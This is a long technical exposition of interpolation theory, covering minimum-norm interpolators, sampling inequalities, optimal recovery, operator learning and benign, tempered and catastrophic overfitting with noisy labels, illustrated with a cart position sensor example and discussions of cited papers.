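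The averaged form of the bound gives R²B²/n = 0.01 for this case, four times the largest squared error of 0.0025. It holds for random readings from any distribution and does not depend on their spacing. Spacing matters much more for the average squared error over the whole second. A norm-1 function cannot be large in every gap at once, and the one with the largest mean square is a single arch of a sine wave inside one gap. For a dense, even set of test times, D² is therefore the squared gap divided by π², or about 0.00001, which is a thousand times smaller than the bound.

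### Fill distance and sampling inequalities

In more than one dimension, readings have no left and right neighbours, so we need another measure of spacing. The fill distance h is the largest distance from any location in the domain to its nearest data point. If we count the known start, f(0) = 0, as a data point along with the 100 readings, h is half a gap, 0.005. The largest error of the straight lines is at most √(h/2) times the norm of f, and their root-mean-square error is at most 2h/π times the norm of f.

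Similar results hold for functions of d inputs. The usual norm, called a Sobolev norm, adds up the squares of the function and its derivatives up to order s and integrates the total. We need s > d/2, because otherwise a function of small norm can take an arbitrarily large value at a point. A sampling inequality then limits the size of a function everywhere by its norm and its values at the data points. Kempf (2026), in *Kernel-based Operator Learning*, uses a version by Le Gia, Sloan and Wendland. If the domain is bounded and its boundary is not too irregular, there are constants C and h₀ such that, whenever h < h₀, every function g in the space satisfies

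root-mean-square of g ≤ C ( hˢ ‖g‖ + h^(d/2) √(Σ g(xᵢ)²) ).

We apply this to g = f − f̂, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator. Since f and f̂ agree at the data points, the last sum is zero. By Pythagoras, the norm of f − f̂ is at most that of f, so the error is at most C hˢ ‖f‖. For the largest error at any single location, the exponent is s − d/2 instead of s. With s = d = 1, the exponents are 1 and 1/2, as in the cart example.

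A sampling inequality is thus an upper limit on D that depends only on the spacing of the data. Numerical analysts call D at a single location the power function. *Kernel Methods for Learning Operators with Multiple Inputs and Outputs* (2026) notes that the smoothness of the kernel determines how fast the power function falls as h shrinks. For n evenly spread points, h is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the mean squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2s/d). Since s > d/2, this is faster than the 1/n rate of the averaged form, though only slightly if s barely exceeds d/2.

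### Why no other method can guarantee much less

Suppose all 100 cart readings are zero. A tent of height 0.05 in one gap and the same tent upside down both have norm 1 and fit the readings. A method that uses only the readings must make the same prediction for both, so at the peak it is wrong by at least 0.05 on one of them. The straight-line fit predicts zero and is wrong there by exactly 0.05 on each. Moving the readings barely helps, since the best arrangement, which ends slightly before t = 1, lowers the largest D² only from 0.0025 to 1/401, or about 0.00249.

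This argument is the basis of optimal recovery, the search for the method with the smallest worst-case error. In *Optimal Learning*, Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2023) consider the smallest ball containing every function that belongs to the assumed class and fits the data. The ball's radius is the smallest error that any method can guarantee, and its centre is the best prediction. In a Hilbert space with a limit on the norm, the centre is the minimum-norm interpolator, as we saw in the previous section. For other norms, the minimum-norm interpolator's error is at most twice the radius.

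For functions of one variable, Binev and colleagues also bound the radius from above and below. With the norm of this section, the radius is at most the largest gap g and at least (1 − ‖f̂‖) g/(4√2). The printed lemma omits the factor 1/(4√2), which appears in the proof. Without this factor, the lower bound is false when all readings are zero, because the radius is then g/π. In d dimensions, evenly spread points attain the best possible rate, n^(−s/d), and random points are worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

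### Many more parameters than data

For the cart we could write down the minimum-norm interpolator directly. When no such formula is available, a common approach is to choose a family of functions with far more parameters than data, such as a wide neural network, and minimise

(root-mean-square training error) + μ‖g‖

over all g in the family, where μ is a small positive number. Binev and colleagues prove that the result is near optimal. For any C > 2, its error is at most C times the smallest error that any method can guarantee, provided that the family is rich enough and μ is small enough.

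The proof compares the minimiser with one other member of the family. Scale the norm so that the true function f has norm at most 1, and suppose the family contains a function of norm at most 1 within δ of f. That function has training error at most δ, so its total score, and therefore the minimiser's, is at most δ + μ. If δ ≤ μ², the minimiser has training error at most μ + μ² and norm at most 1 + μ. It nearly fits the data and nearly belongs to the class, so it lies close to a function that fits the data exactly and belongs to the class. Any two such functions are at most two radii apart, which gives the factor of 2.

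Binev and colleagues present this as an explanation of why over-parameterised models do well. It explains why extra parameters do no harm, since they only make δ smaller, but it relies on the penalty to choose among the fits. In their own experiment, they sampled f(t) = √t/4 at 40 random points and fitted a piecewise linear function with 80 equal pieces. The theory requires about 40⁵ pieces, or 100 million, so the guarantee did not cover the experiment. With the penalty, the root-mean-square error was 0.011. Without it, gradient descent from zero found an exact fit that oscillated wildly and had ten times the error. The parameters here are the heights of the curve at its breakpoints, and gradient descent changes only those next to a data point. The largest gap in the data was 0.108, more than eight pieces wide, so several breakpoints inside it stayed at zero.

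Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest parameter vector, as we saw for linear regression, but small parameters need not mean a smooth function. Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, calculate the effect exactly for sums of waves sampled without noise at evenly spaced points. For example, a function might be the sum of 1,024 waves of increasing frequency, with random coefficients whose typical size is proportional to 1/(k + 1) for wave k, scaled so that the function's expected squared size is 1. At 64 sample points, waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of 64 have identical values, so each pattern in the data could come from any of 16 waves. The fit with the smallest coefficients divides each pattern equally among all 16, and its expected squared error is 1 − 64/1,024, or about 0.94, however smooth the function is.

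If we instead multiply the coefficient of wave k by k + 1 before computing the norm, the fit attributes most of each pattern to the slowest wave that could have produced it. The formula of Xie and colleagues then gives an error of 0.016, compared with 0.018 for an exact fit that uses only the 64 slowest waves. Adding the other 960 waves therefore reduces the error by about a tenth under this smoothness norm, although it makes the prediction much worse under the plain norm.

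Some spare parameters are necessary for a guarantee that covers every continuous function. Mhaskar and Poggio (2018), in *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks*, recall a classical theorem of Faber and Bernstein about fitting data exactly with sums of waves that have only as many coefficients as there are data points. Wherever we place the points, there is a continuous periodic function for which these fits do not converge uniformly as the number of points grows. A later theorem shows that with about three times as many coefficients as evenly spaced points, there is always an exact fit whose largest error is at most three times the smallest possible with those waves. The theorem does not guarantee that a given training method will find this fit.

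### Rough functions and many inputs

The true function may be less smooth than the space requires. The function √t has slope 1/(2√t), and the integral of the squared slope diverges at zero, so √t has no finite norm in the cart's space and no bound based on a norm limit applies to it. The straight lines through n evenly spaced readings still differ from √t by at most 1/(4√n), which is 0.025 for 100 readings. The squared norm of the fit grows without limit, but slowly, from about 2.1 at 100 readings to 4.5 at a million, while D² falls in proportion to 1/n.

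Kempf gives the general version of this result. If the true function has smoothness b, where b is greater than d/2 but less than the smoothness s of the space, the minimum-norm interpolator still converges, at the rate for b. The points must not bunch together, because the constant grows with the ratio of the fill distance to the smallest distance between points. The result does not cover functions with jumps. If f steps from 0 to 1 inside a gap g, the prediction at the midpoint is off by 1/2 however small g is. There D² = g/4 and the norm increase is 1/g, so the bound on the squared error is always 1/4, which is exact but does not improve with more data.

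A high input dimension d is a more serious problem. Because the fill distance h shrinks only like n^(−1/d), the number of points needed to reach a given h grows exponentially with d (the curse of dimensionality). The table shows this scaling without its constants.

| Number of inputs d | h for a million points | Points needed for h = 0.1 | Smallest whole s above d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 10 | 1 |
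| 2 | 0.001 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10¹⁰ | 6 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 51 |

The constants make the bound even weaker in high dimensions. For a million balls of radius h to cover the 100-dimensional unit cube, their total volume must be at least 1, so h must be at least about 2.2. The distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is 5, so most new points are far from all the data. The theorem also applies only to functions with at least 51 derivatives in this case.

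The effect on D is easy to see with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2). Suppose each point has 100 inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two points is then about 200, and even the nearest of a million data points usually has a kernel value below 10⁻¹⁵. The data therefore provide almost no information about the function at a new point, so D² is 1 to many decimal places and the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost exactly zero. For a label of 1 or −1, the squared error and the norm increase are both almost exactly 1.

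The averaged form R²B²/n contains no d, but it doesn't escape the curse of dimensionality, because the dimension affects it through the norm instead of through D. In this example, the smallest-norm function that fits a million labels of 1 or −1 has a squared norm of about a million. B² is at least that large, so the averaged bound is at least 1.

A guarantee in high dimensions therefore needs a stronger assumption than smoothness. *Lengthscale-informed sparse grids for kernel methods in high dimensions* (2025) assumes that some inputs affect the function less than others and so need fewer sample points. Binev and colleagues consider functions that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate efficiently in any dimension. The best error from n samples of such a function falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), but they do not know the exact rate or the best places to sample.

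### Learning maps between functions

Engineers now use this theory to replace slow simulations. An operator is a map from functions to functions. In a standard example, called Darcy flow, the operator maps the permeability at each point in the ground to the pressure of the water there. The learner trains on input-output pairs computed by a simulator, whose outputs contain numerical error but no random noise.

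Researchers often train such a learner on a coarse grid of output locations and then use it on a finer one. Subedi and Tewari (2026) prove in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* that this can fail no matter how much data there is. They construct a family of simple linear operators whose outputs agree on the coarse grid and differ between the grid points, like the two tents but with no limit on slope. One training pair is enough to learn the operator perfectly on the coarse grid. On a grid four times finer, if the input functions have size 1 everywhere, every method has a mean squared error of at least 3/16 for some operator in the family.

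A smoothness condition removes the obstacle. Suppose the true and the predicted outputs, as functions of one variable, each change by at most c·d^α between points a distance d apart. If the coarse grid has N evenly spaced points, the error on the finer grid is then at most 8c²/N^(2α) plus twice the error on the coarse grid. Functions of norm 1 in the cart's space satisfy the condition with c = 1 and α = 1/2. With N = 100 the extra term is 0.08, compared with 0.0025 for the straight lines. It is larger because it covers every learner with equally smooth outputs, while 0.0025 covers only the minimum-norm interpolator.

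Kempf analyses a learner that works in two steps. It describes each input function by k numbers and uses kernel interpolation to learn how those numbers determine the output at m locations. It then fits a smooth function to the predicted values, with a small norm penalty. The errors of the two steps add up. The fitting error depends on the fill distance of the m locations, usually in two or three dimensions. The learning error depends on the fill distance of the N training inputs in k dimensions, so it is subject to the curse of dimensionality.

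In Kempf's Darcy experiment, with 50,000 training pairs and k = 28, the error fell like m^(−1.03) once m exceeded about 120. Kempf compares this with a predicted rate of 1/m, which assumes that the output kernel, Matérn-3/2, has smoothness 2 in two dimensions. But the rule Kempf applies to another Matérn kernel would give this one smoothness 2.5, and a predicted rate of m^(−1.25). The measured and predicted rates therefore agree less closely than they appear to, although the range of m may have been too small to show the final rate.

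A second experiment isolated the learning error. For the Poisson equation, −Δv = u, the left side at any location is a linear measurement of the unknown output v, and its label u is known without running the simulator. Adding such measurements to exact output values reduced the error at every m Kempf tested. With learned output values, the error stopped falling at about 0.023, because the added measurements could not correct errors from the learning step.

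Kempf derives that N must grow like m to the power k(2σ − d)/(d(2α − k)) to keep the learning error from dominating, where σ is the smoothness of the outputs and α that of the learned map. For Darcy flow with k = 20, d = 2, σ = 2.5 and the same type of kernel in both steps, α is 11.5, so N must grow like m¹⁰. In the experiment, N = m was enough, and larger training sets gave no visible improvement. The guarantee covers the worst map in the class, and the Darcy map is evidently much easier to learn.

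## Nearest neighbours and kernel methods fitted to noisy data

Suppose each reading from the previous section's cart position sensor now contains an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². As the number of readings grows, no function with norm below a fixed limit can fit them all, so the earlier guarantees no longer apply. Some exact fits still predict well because of how they weight the training labels.

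For many methods, the prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, whose weights depend on the inputs alone. The expected squared loss on a new label at x is then

σ² + σ² Σ wᵢ² + (Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) − f(x))².

The new label's noise contributes σ², and the noise in the training labels contributes σ² Σ wᵢ². The last term is the squared error that would remain without noise. At a training input, an exact fit gives that input's label weight 1 and the others weight 0, so the loss is 2σ², as we found in the introduction. At other inputs the weights can be spread over many labels, which averages out their noise.

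### Copying the nearest label

The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the label of the closest training input. It interpolates because every training input is its own closest neighbour. As the sample grows, the closest input gets closer to x, and if f is continuous, the last term in the formula tends to zero. One label still has all the weight, so the loss tends to 2σ².

For classification, let η be the probability that a label at x is 1 rather than 0. With a large sample, the label copied from the nearest neighbour and the new label at x are independent draws with nearly the same η, so they differ with probability about 2η(1 − η). The best classifier always predicts the more common label at x and errs with probability R = min(η, 1 − η). The nearest-neighbour error is therefore about 2R(1 − R), which is at most 2R, as Cover and Hart proved in 1967. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at every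 x, the nearest-neighbour rule errs about 18% of the time and the best classifier 10%.

### Straight lines between noisy readings

The cart's minimum-norm interpolator joins the readings with straight lines. At a fraction w of the way from one reading to the next, it gives them weights 1 − w and w. The noise term is σ²((1 − w)² + w²), which equals σ² at either reading and σ²/2 halfway between them. A new time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap, so the average is

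σ² ∫₀¹ ((1 − w)² + w²) dw = σ² (1/3 + 1/3) = (2/3)σ².

The noise in the new label brings the loss to (5/3)σ², provided the readings are dense enough that the true function is nearly straight between them. This holds whether the readings are evenly or randomly spaced, because the average loss is the same in a gap of any length. More data won't reduce the loss, because each prediction still uses only two labels.

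The same method works with d inputs if we divide the space into simplices (triangles for two inputs, tetrahedra for three) with data points at the corners. The prediction is then a weighted average of d + 1 labels. At a random point in a simplex, the average square of each weight is 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so the noise term averages 2σ²/(d + 2). Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) prove in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that for evenly distributed inputs and a smooth true function, the excess over σ² tends to at most this amount as the sample grows. The amount is a sixth of σ² with ten inputs and about a fiftieth with a hundred. They call this decrease a blessing of dimensionality, but add that the curse of dimensionality remains, since the corners must still be close enough together for f to be nearly linear between them.

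### Why the norm bound diverges

With n evenly spaced readings of the cart, the difference between two neighbouring errors has variance 2σ². The line joining them covers a distance of 1/n, so each gap adds about 2nσ² to the expected squared norm, and the n gaps together add about 2n²σ². Divided by n, this norm limits the average squared error on the next reading only to about 2nσ². The averaged form of the bound gives the same figure.

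The table gives the figures for a cart moving at constant speed, f(t) = t, with σ = 0.1. The last three columns are for a new reading halfway between two old ones.

| Readings n | Squared norm of the fit | Bound from the norm, ‖f̂‖²/n | D² | Expected norm increase | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.0025 | 6 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 2 million | 200 | 0.000025 | 600 | 0.015 |
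| 1,000,000 | 20 billion | 20,000 | 0.00000025 | 60,000 | 0.015 |

The loss averaged over all new times is (5/3)σ², or about 0.017, for every n. With a million readings, the bound is more than a million times larger.

The averaged form requires readings at independent random times. The expected squared norm is then infinite for every n above 1, because two neighbouring readings a distance g apart add about 2σ²/g to the squared norm, and random times produce enough very small gaps to make the average of 1/g infinite. In a typical sample the squared norm is finite, but it grows like 2σ²n² ln n, faster than on the even grid. The loss is still (5/3)σ².

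The sample-dependent error bound still holds, and in each row of the table D² times the norm increase equals the loss. The problem comes from two steps in deriving the averaged form. One replaces every D² with the constant R² = 1, which discards the small distances that offset the growing norm. The other assumes a limit on the final norm, which does not hold with noisy labels. Using the true D² corrects the calculation but does not explain the loss, because the norm increase is itself the loss divided by D².

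### Kernels of fixed smoothness

A method is consistent if its expected loss approaches σ², the lowest possible value, as the sample grows. Straight-line interpolation is not consistent, and neither is a wide class of minimum-norm interpolators when the number of input variables stays fixed. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower, on labels with errors of +1 or −1. They proved that, for an odd number of input variables, the average squared distance between the fit and the true function stays above a positive constant with probability approaching 1, however c is chosen, even after seeing the data.

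The proof treats narrow and wide kernels separately. If c is large compared with n^(1/d), the fit consists of narrow spikes and falls almost to zero between the data points, so it misses the true function there, provided that function is not zero everywhere. If c is smaller, the fit is too smooth to change quickly near a wrong label, so the error spreads into the space around that point.

*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) summarises later work that covers more kernels. Buchholz extended the result to every fixed dimension and to Sobolev spaces of smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4. Beaglehole and colleagues treated evenly spaced data and other kernels that depend only on x − x′. Li and colleagues covered more general kernels but proved a slightly weaker result, in which the error may fall, but more slowly than any negative power of n. Yang's own result uses stricter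 error measures that also count errors in the function's derivatives. These measures run from γ = 0 (mean squared error) towards γ = 1 (the full squared norm), and the error in the cart's space grows almost as fast as n^(2γ). Near γ = 1 this matches the n² growth we found for the norm.

### Why the error spreads around a noisy point

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the inconsistency result beyond Hilbert spaces. It uses a norm that sums the integrals of the p-th powers of the derivatives up to order k, for any p ≥ 1. The result also covers every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest, so a learner that slightly misses the minimum is still inconsistent.

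The first of the proof's three steps constructs one exact fit to get an upper bound on the smallest norm. The fit has a bump at each data point, as high as the label and narrow enough not to touch its neighbours. A bump of radius r adds about r^(d−kp) to the p-th power of the norm. Neighbouring points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, so n bumps of about that radius add up to about n^(kp/d). The p-th power of the minimum-norm interpolator's norm cannot exceed this total.

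The next step is to find a fixed share of the data points whose labels are seriously wrong and which are not unusually close to any other point. Around each of these, the norm limits how fast the fit can move back towards the true function. The balls around the points do not overlap, so they share the total of n^(kp/d), and most have only about n^(kp/d−1) each. By a Sobolev inequality, the fit then changes only slightly over a distance of a small constant times n^(−1/d), so it stays wrong throughout a ball whose volume is proportional to 1/n. The number of such balls is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

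In the cart example, the squared norm of about 2n²σ² averages about 2nσ² per gap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a fit with this much squared slope in a gap changes by at most √(2nσ²·r) over a distance r within it. For r = 1/(8n), an eighth of a gap, the change is at most σ/2. So if a reading is wrong by σ, the fit is still wrong by at least σ/2 an eighth of a gap away, assuming the true position has barely changed.

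The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. Above the upper limit, the contribution of a single bump has infinite variance because random data points sometimes fall very close together. The cart's space has k = 1, p = 2 and d = 1, so k is above this range, although the direct calculation gives the same conclusion. Rakhlin and Zhai's proof needs at least three inputs because it uses an average of inverse distances that is infinite on the line.

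The guaranteed error shrinks quickly as we allow larger norms. With d = 3, k = 2 and p = 2, it is proportional to the inverse sixth power of the factor by which the norm may exceed the minimum, so doubling that factor divides the guaranteed error by 64. A consistent exact fit must return to the true function within a vanishing fraction of the distance to the next data point, which requires a norm much larger than the minimum.

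### Exact fits with very narrow spikes

Belkin and colleagues construct such a fit by predicting, at each point x, a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest training inputs. An input at distance r from x has weight (r/r₊)^(−δ), where r₊ is the distance to the (k+1)th nearest input and δ is positive. As x approaches a training input, that input's weight grows without limit and the prediction approaches its label, so the method interpolates. Elsewhere the weights are of similar size, and the noise averages out.

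For 0 < δ < d/2, a smooth true function and inputs spread evenly over a region with a regular boundary, they prove that the excess loss is at most

A² E[r₊^(2α)] + σ² (k e^(−k/4) + d/(c₀(d − 2δ)k)).

A and α describe how smooth f is (f changes by at most A·r^α over a distance r), and c₀ depends on the region's shape. The first term is the error from using labels some distance away, which grows with k. The second is the remaining noise, which falls roughly as 1/k. Choosing k proportional to n^(2α/(2α+d)) balances the two terms, and the excess loss falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)). No method can achieve a faster rate over this class of functions, whether or not it interpolates. With one input and α = 1, this means using about 10,000 neighbours for a million readings.

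The condition δ < d/2 keeps the average squared weight finite. With one input and δ = 1/4, the noise term is close to 1.125σ²/k for large k, an eighth more than for a plain average of k labels. Fitting the data exactly adds little error because the spikes are extremely narrow. With k = 100, the nearest label has half the total weight only when its distance is about three billionths of r₊.

The norm does not help explain this success. Near a noisy reading, the difference between the fit and the label is proportional to distance^δ, so the integral of the fit's squared slope is infinite whenever δ ≤ 1/2. Every fit that the theorem covers therefore has infinite norm in the cart's space, and the sample-dependent bound does not limit its loss.

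A consistent classifier can also still be wrong at some inputs. Belkin and colleagues show that when a consistent interpolating classifier learns from noisy labels, the probability of a wrong prediction shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the inputs where it is wrong eventually lie arbitrarily close to every input. They suggest this as a possible mechanism for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Random testing seldom finds such inputs, but a deliberate search easily can. An older interpolating method, by Devroye and colleagues, averages all labels with weights that grow without bound near the data points. Its average error goes to zero, but when the true function is constant and the labels are noisy, its predictions almost surely fail to converge at any fixed input.

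Kernel methods can behave similarly. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Haas and colleagues that kernel interpolation can be consistent in fixed dimension if the kernel's width is chosen appropriately. The kernel in that result is a smooth kernel plus a small, very narrow one that produces the spikes. Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem rules out consistency for rescaled Laplace kernels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

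*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their expected loss for a fixed task as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the loss tends to the Bayes loss, tempered if it tends to a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the limiting error is no better than random guessing.

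Overfitting is benign for the scheme with singular weights, tempered for straight lines between readings, and catastrophic for the lowest-degree polynomial that passes through every reading. With 11 evenly spaced readings, the polynomial's noise term halfway between the first two is about 95σ², compared with σ²/2 for straight lines. With 21 readings, it is about 6.6 million σ². The polynomial gives individual labels large weights with alternating signs, so the errors grow instead of averaging out.

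For minimum-norm interpolation with a kernel, the harm from overfitting depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. We can split any function in the space into components, ordered from slowly to rapidly varying, and a component has a large eigenvalue if the norm penalises it only lightly. Mallinar and colleagues find that if the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α), with α > 1, the loss from noise tends to ασ², so overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess over σ² is σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and overfitting is catastrophic.

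The derivation approximates the components as independent Gaussian variables. The eigenvalues of the cart's kernel, min(s, t), fall as 1/i², so the formula predicts a loss of 2σ², while the exact value is (5/3)σ². The predicted class is correct, but the formula overstates the excess over the noise variance σ² by half.

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) turns this into a general test based on the effective rank r_k, which is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th divided by the largest of them. It is roughly the number of components that share the remaining weight. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. When the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), k/r_k tends to α − 1, which equals the excess loss in units of σ². Benign overfitting requires the eigenvalues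 to fall so slowly that their sum is barely finite, a condition that also appears in linear regression with many weak features.

### Kernel interpolation with many inputs

The input dimension d stayed fixed in these results. Liang and Rakhlin (2020), in *Just Interpolate*, let d grow in proportion to the sample size. For kernels of the form K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d), where h is a smooth nonlinear function, they prove that the minimum-norm interpolator can then avoid much of the prediction error caused by noise, without any penalty on the norm.

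The kernel matrix explains how. With many inputs, two different data points are nearly perpendicular, so ⟨x, x′⟩/d is close to zero and h is almost equal to its tangent line there. For a point paired with itself, ⟨x, x⟩/d is not small but close to τ, the average variance of the inputs, and h differs from its tangent by

γ = h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ.

The kernel matrix is therefore approximately that of a linear model plus γ times the identity matrix. Ridge regression also adds a multiple of the identity, so at new inputs the interpolating fit behaves like a penalised linear fit, even though it reproduces every training label. For h(t) = exp(2t) and τ = 0.5, h(τ) is 2.718 and the tangent is 2, so γ is 0.718.

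The theorem bounds the average squared distance between the fit and the true function f* by V + B, plus a remainder that vanishes as n and d grow. The noise term is

V = (8σ²‖Σ‖/d) Σⱼ λⱼ/(γ/β + λⱼ)²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, ‖Σ‖ its largest eigenvalue, and β = h′(0). The λⱼ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d, with a small correction if the inputs are not centred. V comes from the sum of squared weights Σ wᵢ² at a new input. A larger γ keeps these weights small, and with a linear kernel, where γ = 0, small eigenvalues can make V very large.

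The other term is the error that would remain without noise:

B = ‖f*‖² · min over k of { (1/n) Σ_{j>k} μⱼ + 2M√(k/n) },

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix in decreasing order and M is the largest value of K(x, x). The proof of this part starts from the sample-dependent bound. Without noise, the squared error at a new input is at most D²‖f*‖², and the expression in braces is, up to a remainder, an upper limit on the average of D² over new inputs. The bound thus keeps its explanatory role for the true function, while a separate calculation handles the noise. Both terms can be computed from the training inputs, given guesses for σ² and ‖f*‖.

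The two terms trade off against each other. Liang and Rakhlin evaluated them, leaving out constant factors, for 2,000 data points with 100 inputs. When the variance of the inputs was concentrated in a few directions, the implicit penalty γ/β was only 0.005, V was 9.5 and B was 0.08. When the variance was spread almost evenly, the penalty was 0.75, V was 0.06 and B was 1.6. Neither total is small, but both terms go to zero in some cases, for example when n exceeds d and the inputs vary only in a small and shrinking fraction of the d directions.

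They also tested kernel interpolation on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they labelled one digit 1 and the other −1, and trained on about 10,000 images with a Gaussian kernel whose squared distances were divided by 784. Of the penalties 0, 0.1 and 1, zero gave the lowest out-of-sample loss for all 45 pairs. When they compared zero with a finer grid of penalties starting at 0.01, it gave the lowest loss for all but one pair.

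This is good evidence that interpolation does no harm on such data, but weaker evidence about noise, because people seldom mislabel clear digits. The experiment therefore tests B more than V. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables. Liang and Rakhlin call this a strong assumption, and images need not satisfy it. They point out that with many uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, both the actual loss from noise and the bound on it are large.

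If a kernel has a built-in penalty, an extra penalty should help only when the built-in one is too weak. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds a pattern of this kind in the same high-dimensional limit. It follows gradient descent to an exact fit and compares kernels by the relative strength of two parts, one that matches the rule behind the labels and one that can fit the random labels. For some kernels, the out-of-sample loss reaches its minimum and then rises, so stopping early helps. For others, the loss falls until the fit is exact, but a different kernel would do better. A kernel at the boundary between the two groups, trained to an exact fit, has the lowest loss of any kernel in the comparison at any training time, even with many random labels.

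## Linear regression with barely enough features to fit exactly

The built-in penalty that can protect other kernels from label noise is zero for a linear kernel, so the effect of noisy labels on a linear model depends mainly on its number of features p. When p is only slightly larger than the number of examples n, the minimum-norm interpolator predicts very badly. Its loss falls again as p grows further.

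### One example, several features

Suppose the label of an input x is w·x + ε, where w is the vector of true coefficients and ε is label noise with variance σ². The p features of x are independent and standard normal. The minimum-norm fit to a single example (x, y) is b̂ = yx/‖x‖². The noise contributes εx/‖x‖² to this fit, a vector of squared length ε²/‖x‖².

With one feature, x may be close to zero. If x = 0.1, noise of 0.5 shifts the fitted slope by 5. With many features, ‖x‖² is a sum of many squares and is rarely small. The average of 1/‖x‖² is infinite for one or two features and 1/(p − 2) for p ≥ 3. With 100 features, fitting the same noise takes only tiny changes in many coefficients.

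Because the features are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared difference between the prediction and w·x at a new input equals the squared length of w − b̂. This is also the excess loss, the amount by which the expected loss exceeds σ².

### The exact loss

With n examples in the rows of X, w − b̂ is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One is the part of w perpendicular to every training input, which is missing from the fit because b̂ has no component in those directions. The training inputs span n of the p dimensions, in random directions, so this part makes up a fraction 1 − n/p of ‖w‖² on average.

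The other part comes from the noise and has squared length εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where ε now stands for the vector of all n label errors. Its expected value is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from one training input to the span of the others. That squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, so the average of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). For p of at least n + 2, the expected excess loss is therefore

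σ² n/(p − n − 1) + ‖w‖² (1 − n/p).

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves this formula and its counterpart for fewer features than examples. When p is at most n − 2, ordinary least squares has an excess loss of σ² p/(n − p − 1), none of it from missed signal. The expected loss is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1, because rare samples with one input almost in the span of the others produce very large errors. The table gives the two terms for 100 examples.

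| Features p | Noise term | Missed share of ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.90 |

Every exact fit has an error at least as large as the noise term, even one chosen with knowledge of w. Any exact fit b satisfies X(b − w) = ε, and the shortest vector b − w that does so is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) analyses this minimum error for a broader range of features and shows that it tends to zero as the number of features grows.

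The minimum-norm fit also has error from the signal it misses. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the signal as "bleeding" into other features. For example, if the true coefficients are w = (1, 0) and the only training input is (1, 1), the label without noise is 1 and the fit is (0.5, 0.5). At the input (1, −1) it predicts 0 instead of 1. Methods that select a few features can avoid this, but they also concentrate the noise on those features, which does more harm. When only a few true coefficients are nonzero, Muthukumar and colleagues therefore first recover the signal with a few features and then spread the noise over all the features.

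### Reading the peak through the bound

For one new input, D² is its squared distance to the span of the training inputs. The span leaves p − n dimensions free, so D² averages p − n, while the input's squared length averages p. With 100 examples and 110 features, D² is about 10 and the squared length about 110. Correcting an error e at the new input increases the squared norm by e²/D², as before, so a shorter distance means a larger increase.

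In this model we can calculate the expected norm increase without looking at a prediction error. The noise contributes σ² n/(p − n − 1) to the expected squared norm of the fit to n examples, and σ² (n + 1)/(p − n − 2) with one more example. The difference is

σ² (p − 1)/((p − n − 1)(p − n − 2)).

We can recover the loss from the norm increase using the average of 1/D², which is 1/(p − n − 2). The part of the squared error that comes from noise depends only on the new label's noise, the old labels' noise and the part of the new input inside the span, so it is independent of D². The expected norm increase is therefore the expected squared error times 1/(p − n − 2). Multiplying the expected increase by p − n − 2 gives σ² (p − 1)/(p − n − 1), which equals σ² + σ² n/(p − n − 1), the loss we found above.

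| Features p | Average D² | Norm increase from noise | Expected loss from noise, including the new label's | p/(p − n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 1.51σ² | 12.1σ² | 11 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.021σ² | 2.01σ² | 2 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.0012σ² | 1.11σ² | 1.11 |

Going from 1,000 features down to 110 divides the average D² by 90 but multiplies the norm increase by about 1,200, so the loss rises about elevenfold. The norm increase grows faster than D² shrinks for two reasons. A short distance means that fitting the new label takes a large increase in norm. Fitting the old labels also took large increases, for the same reason, so the existing fit already contains large errors.

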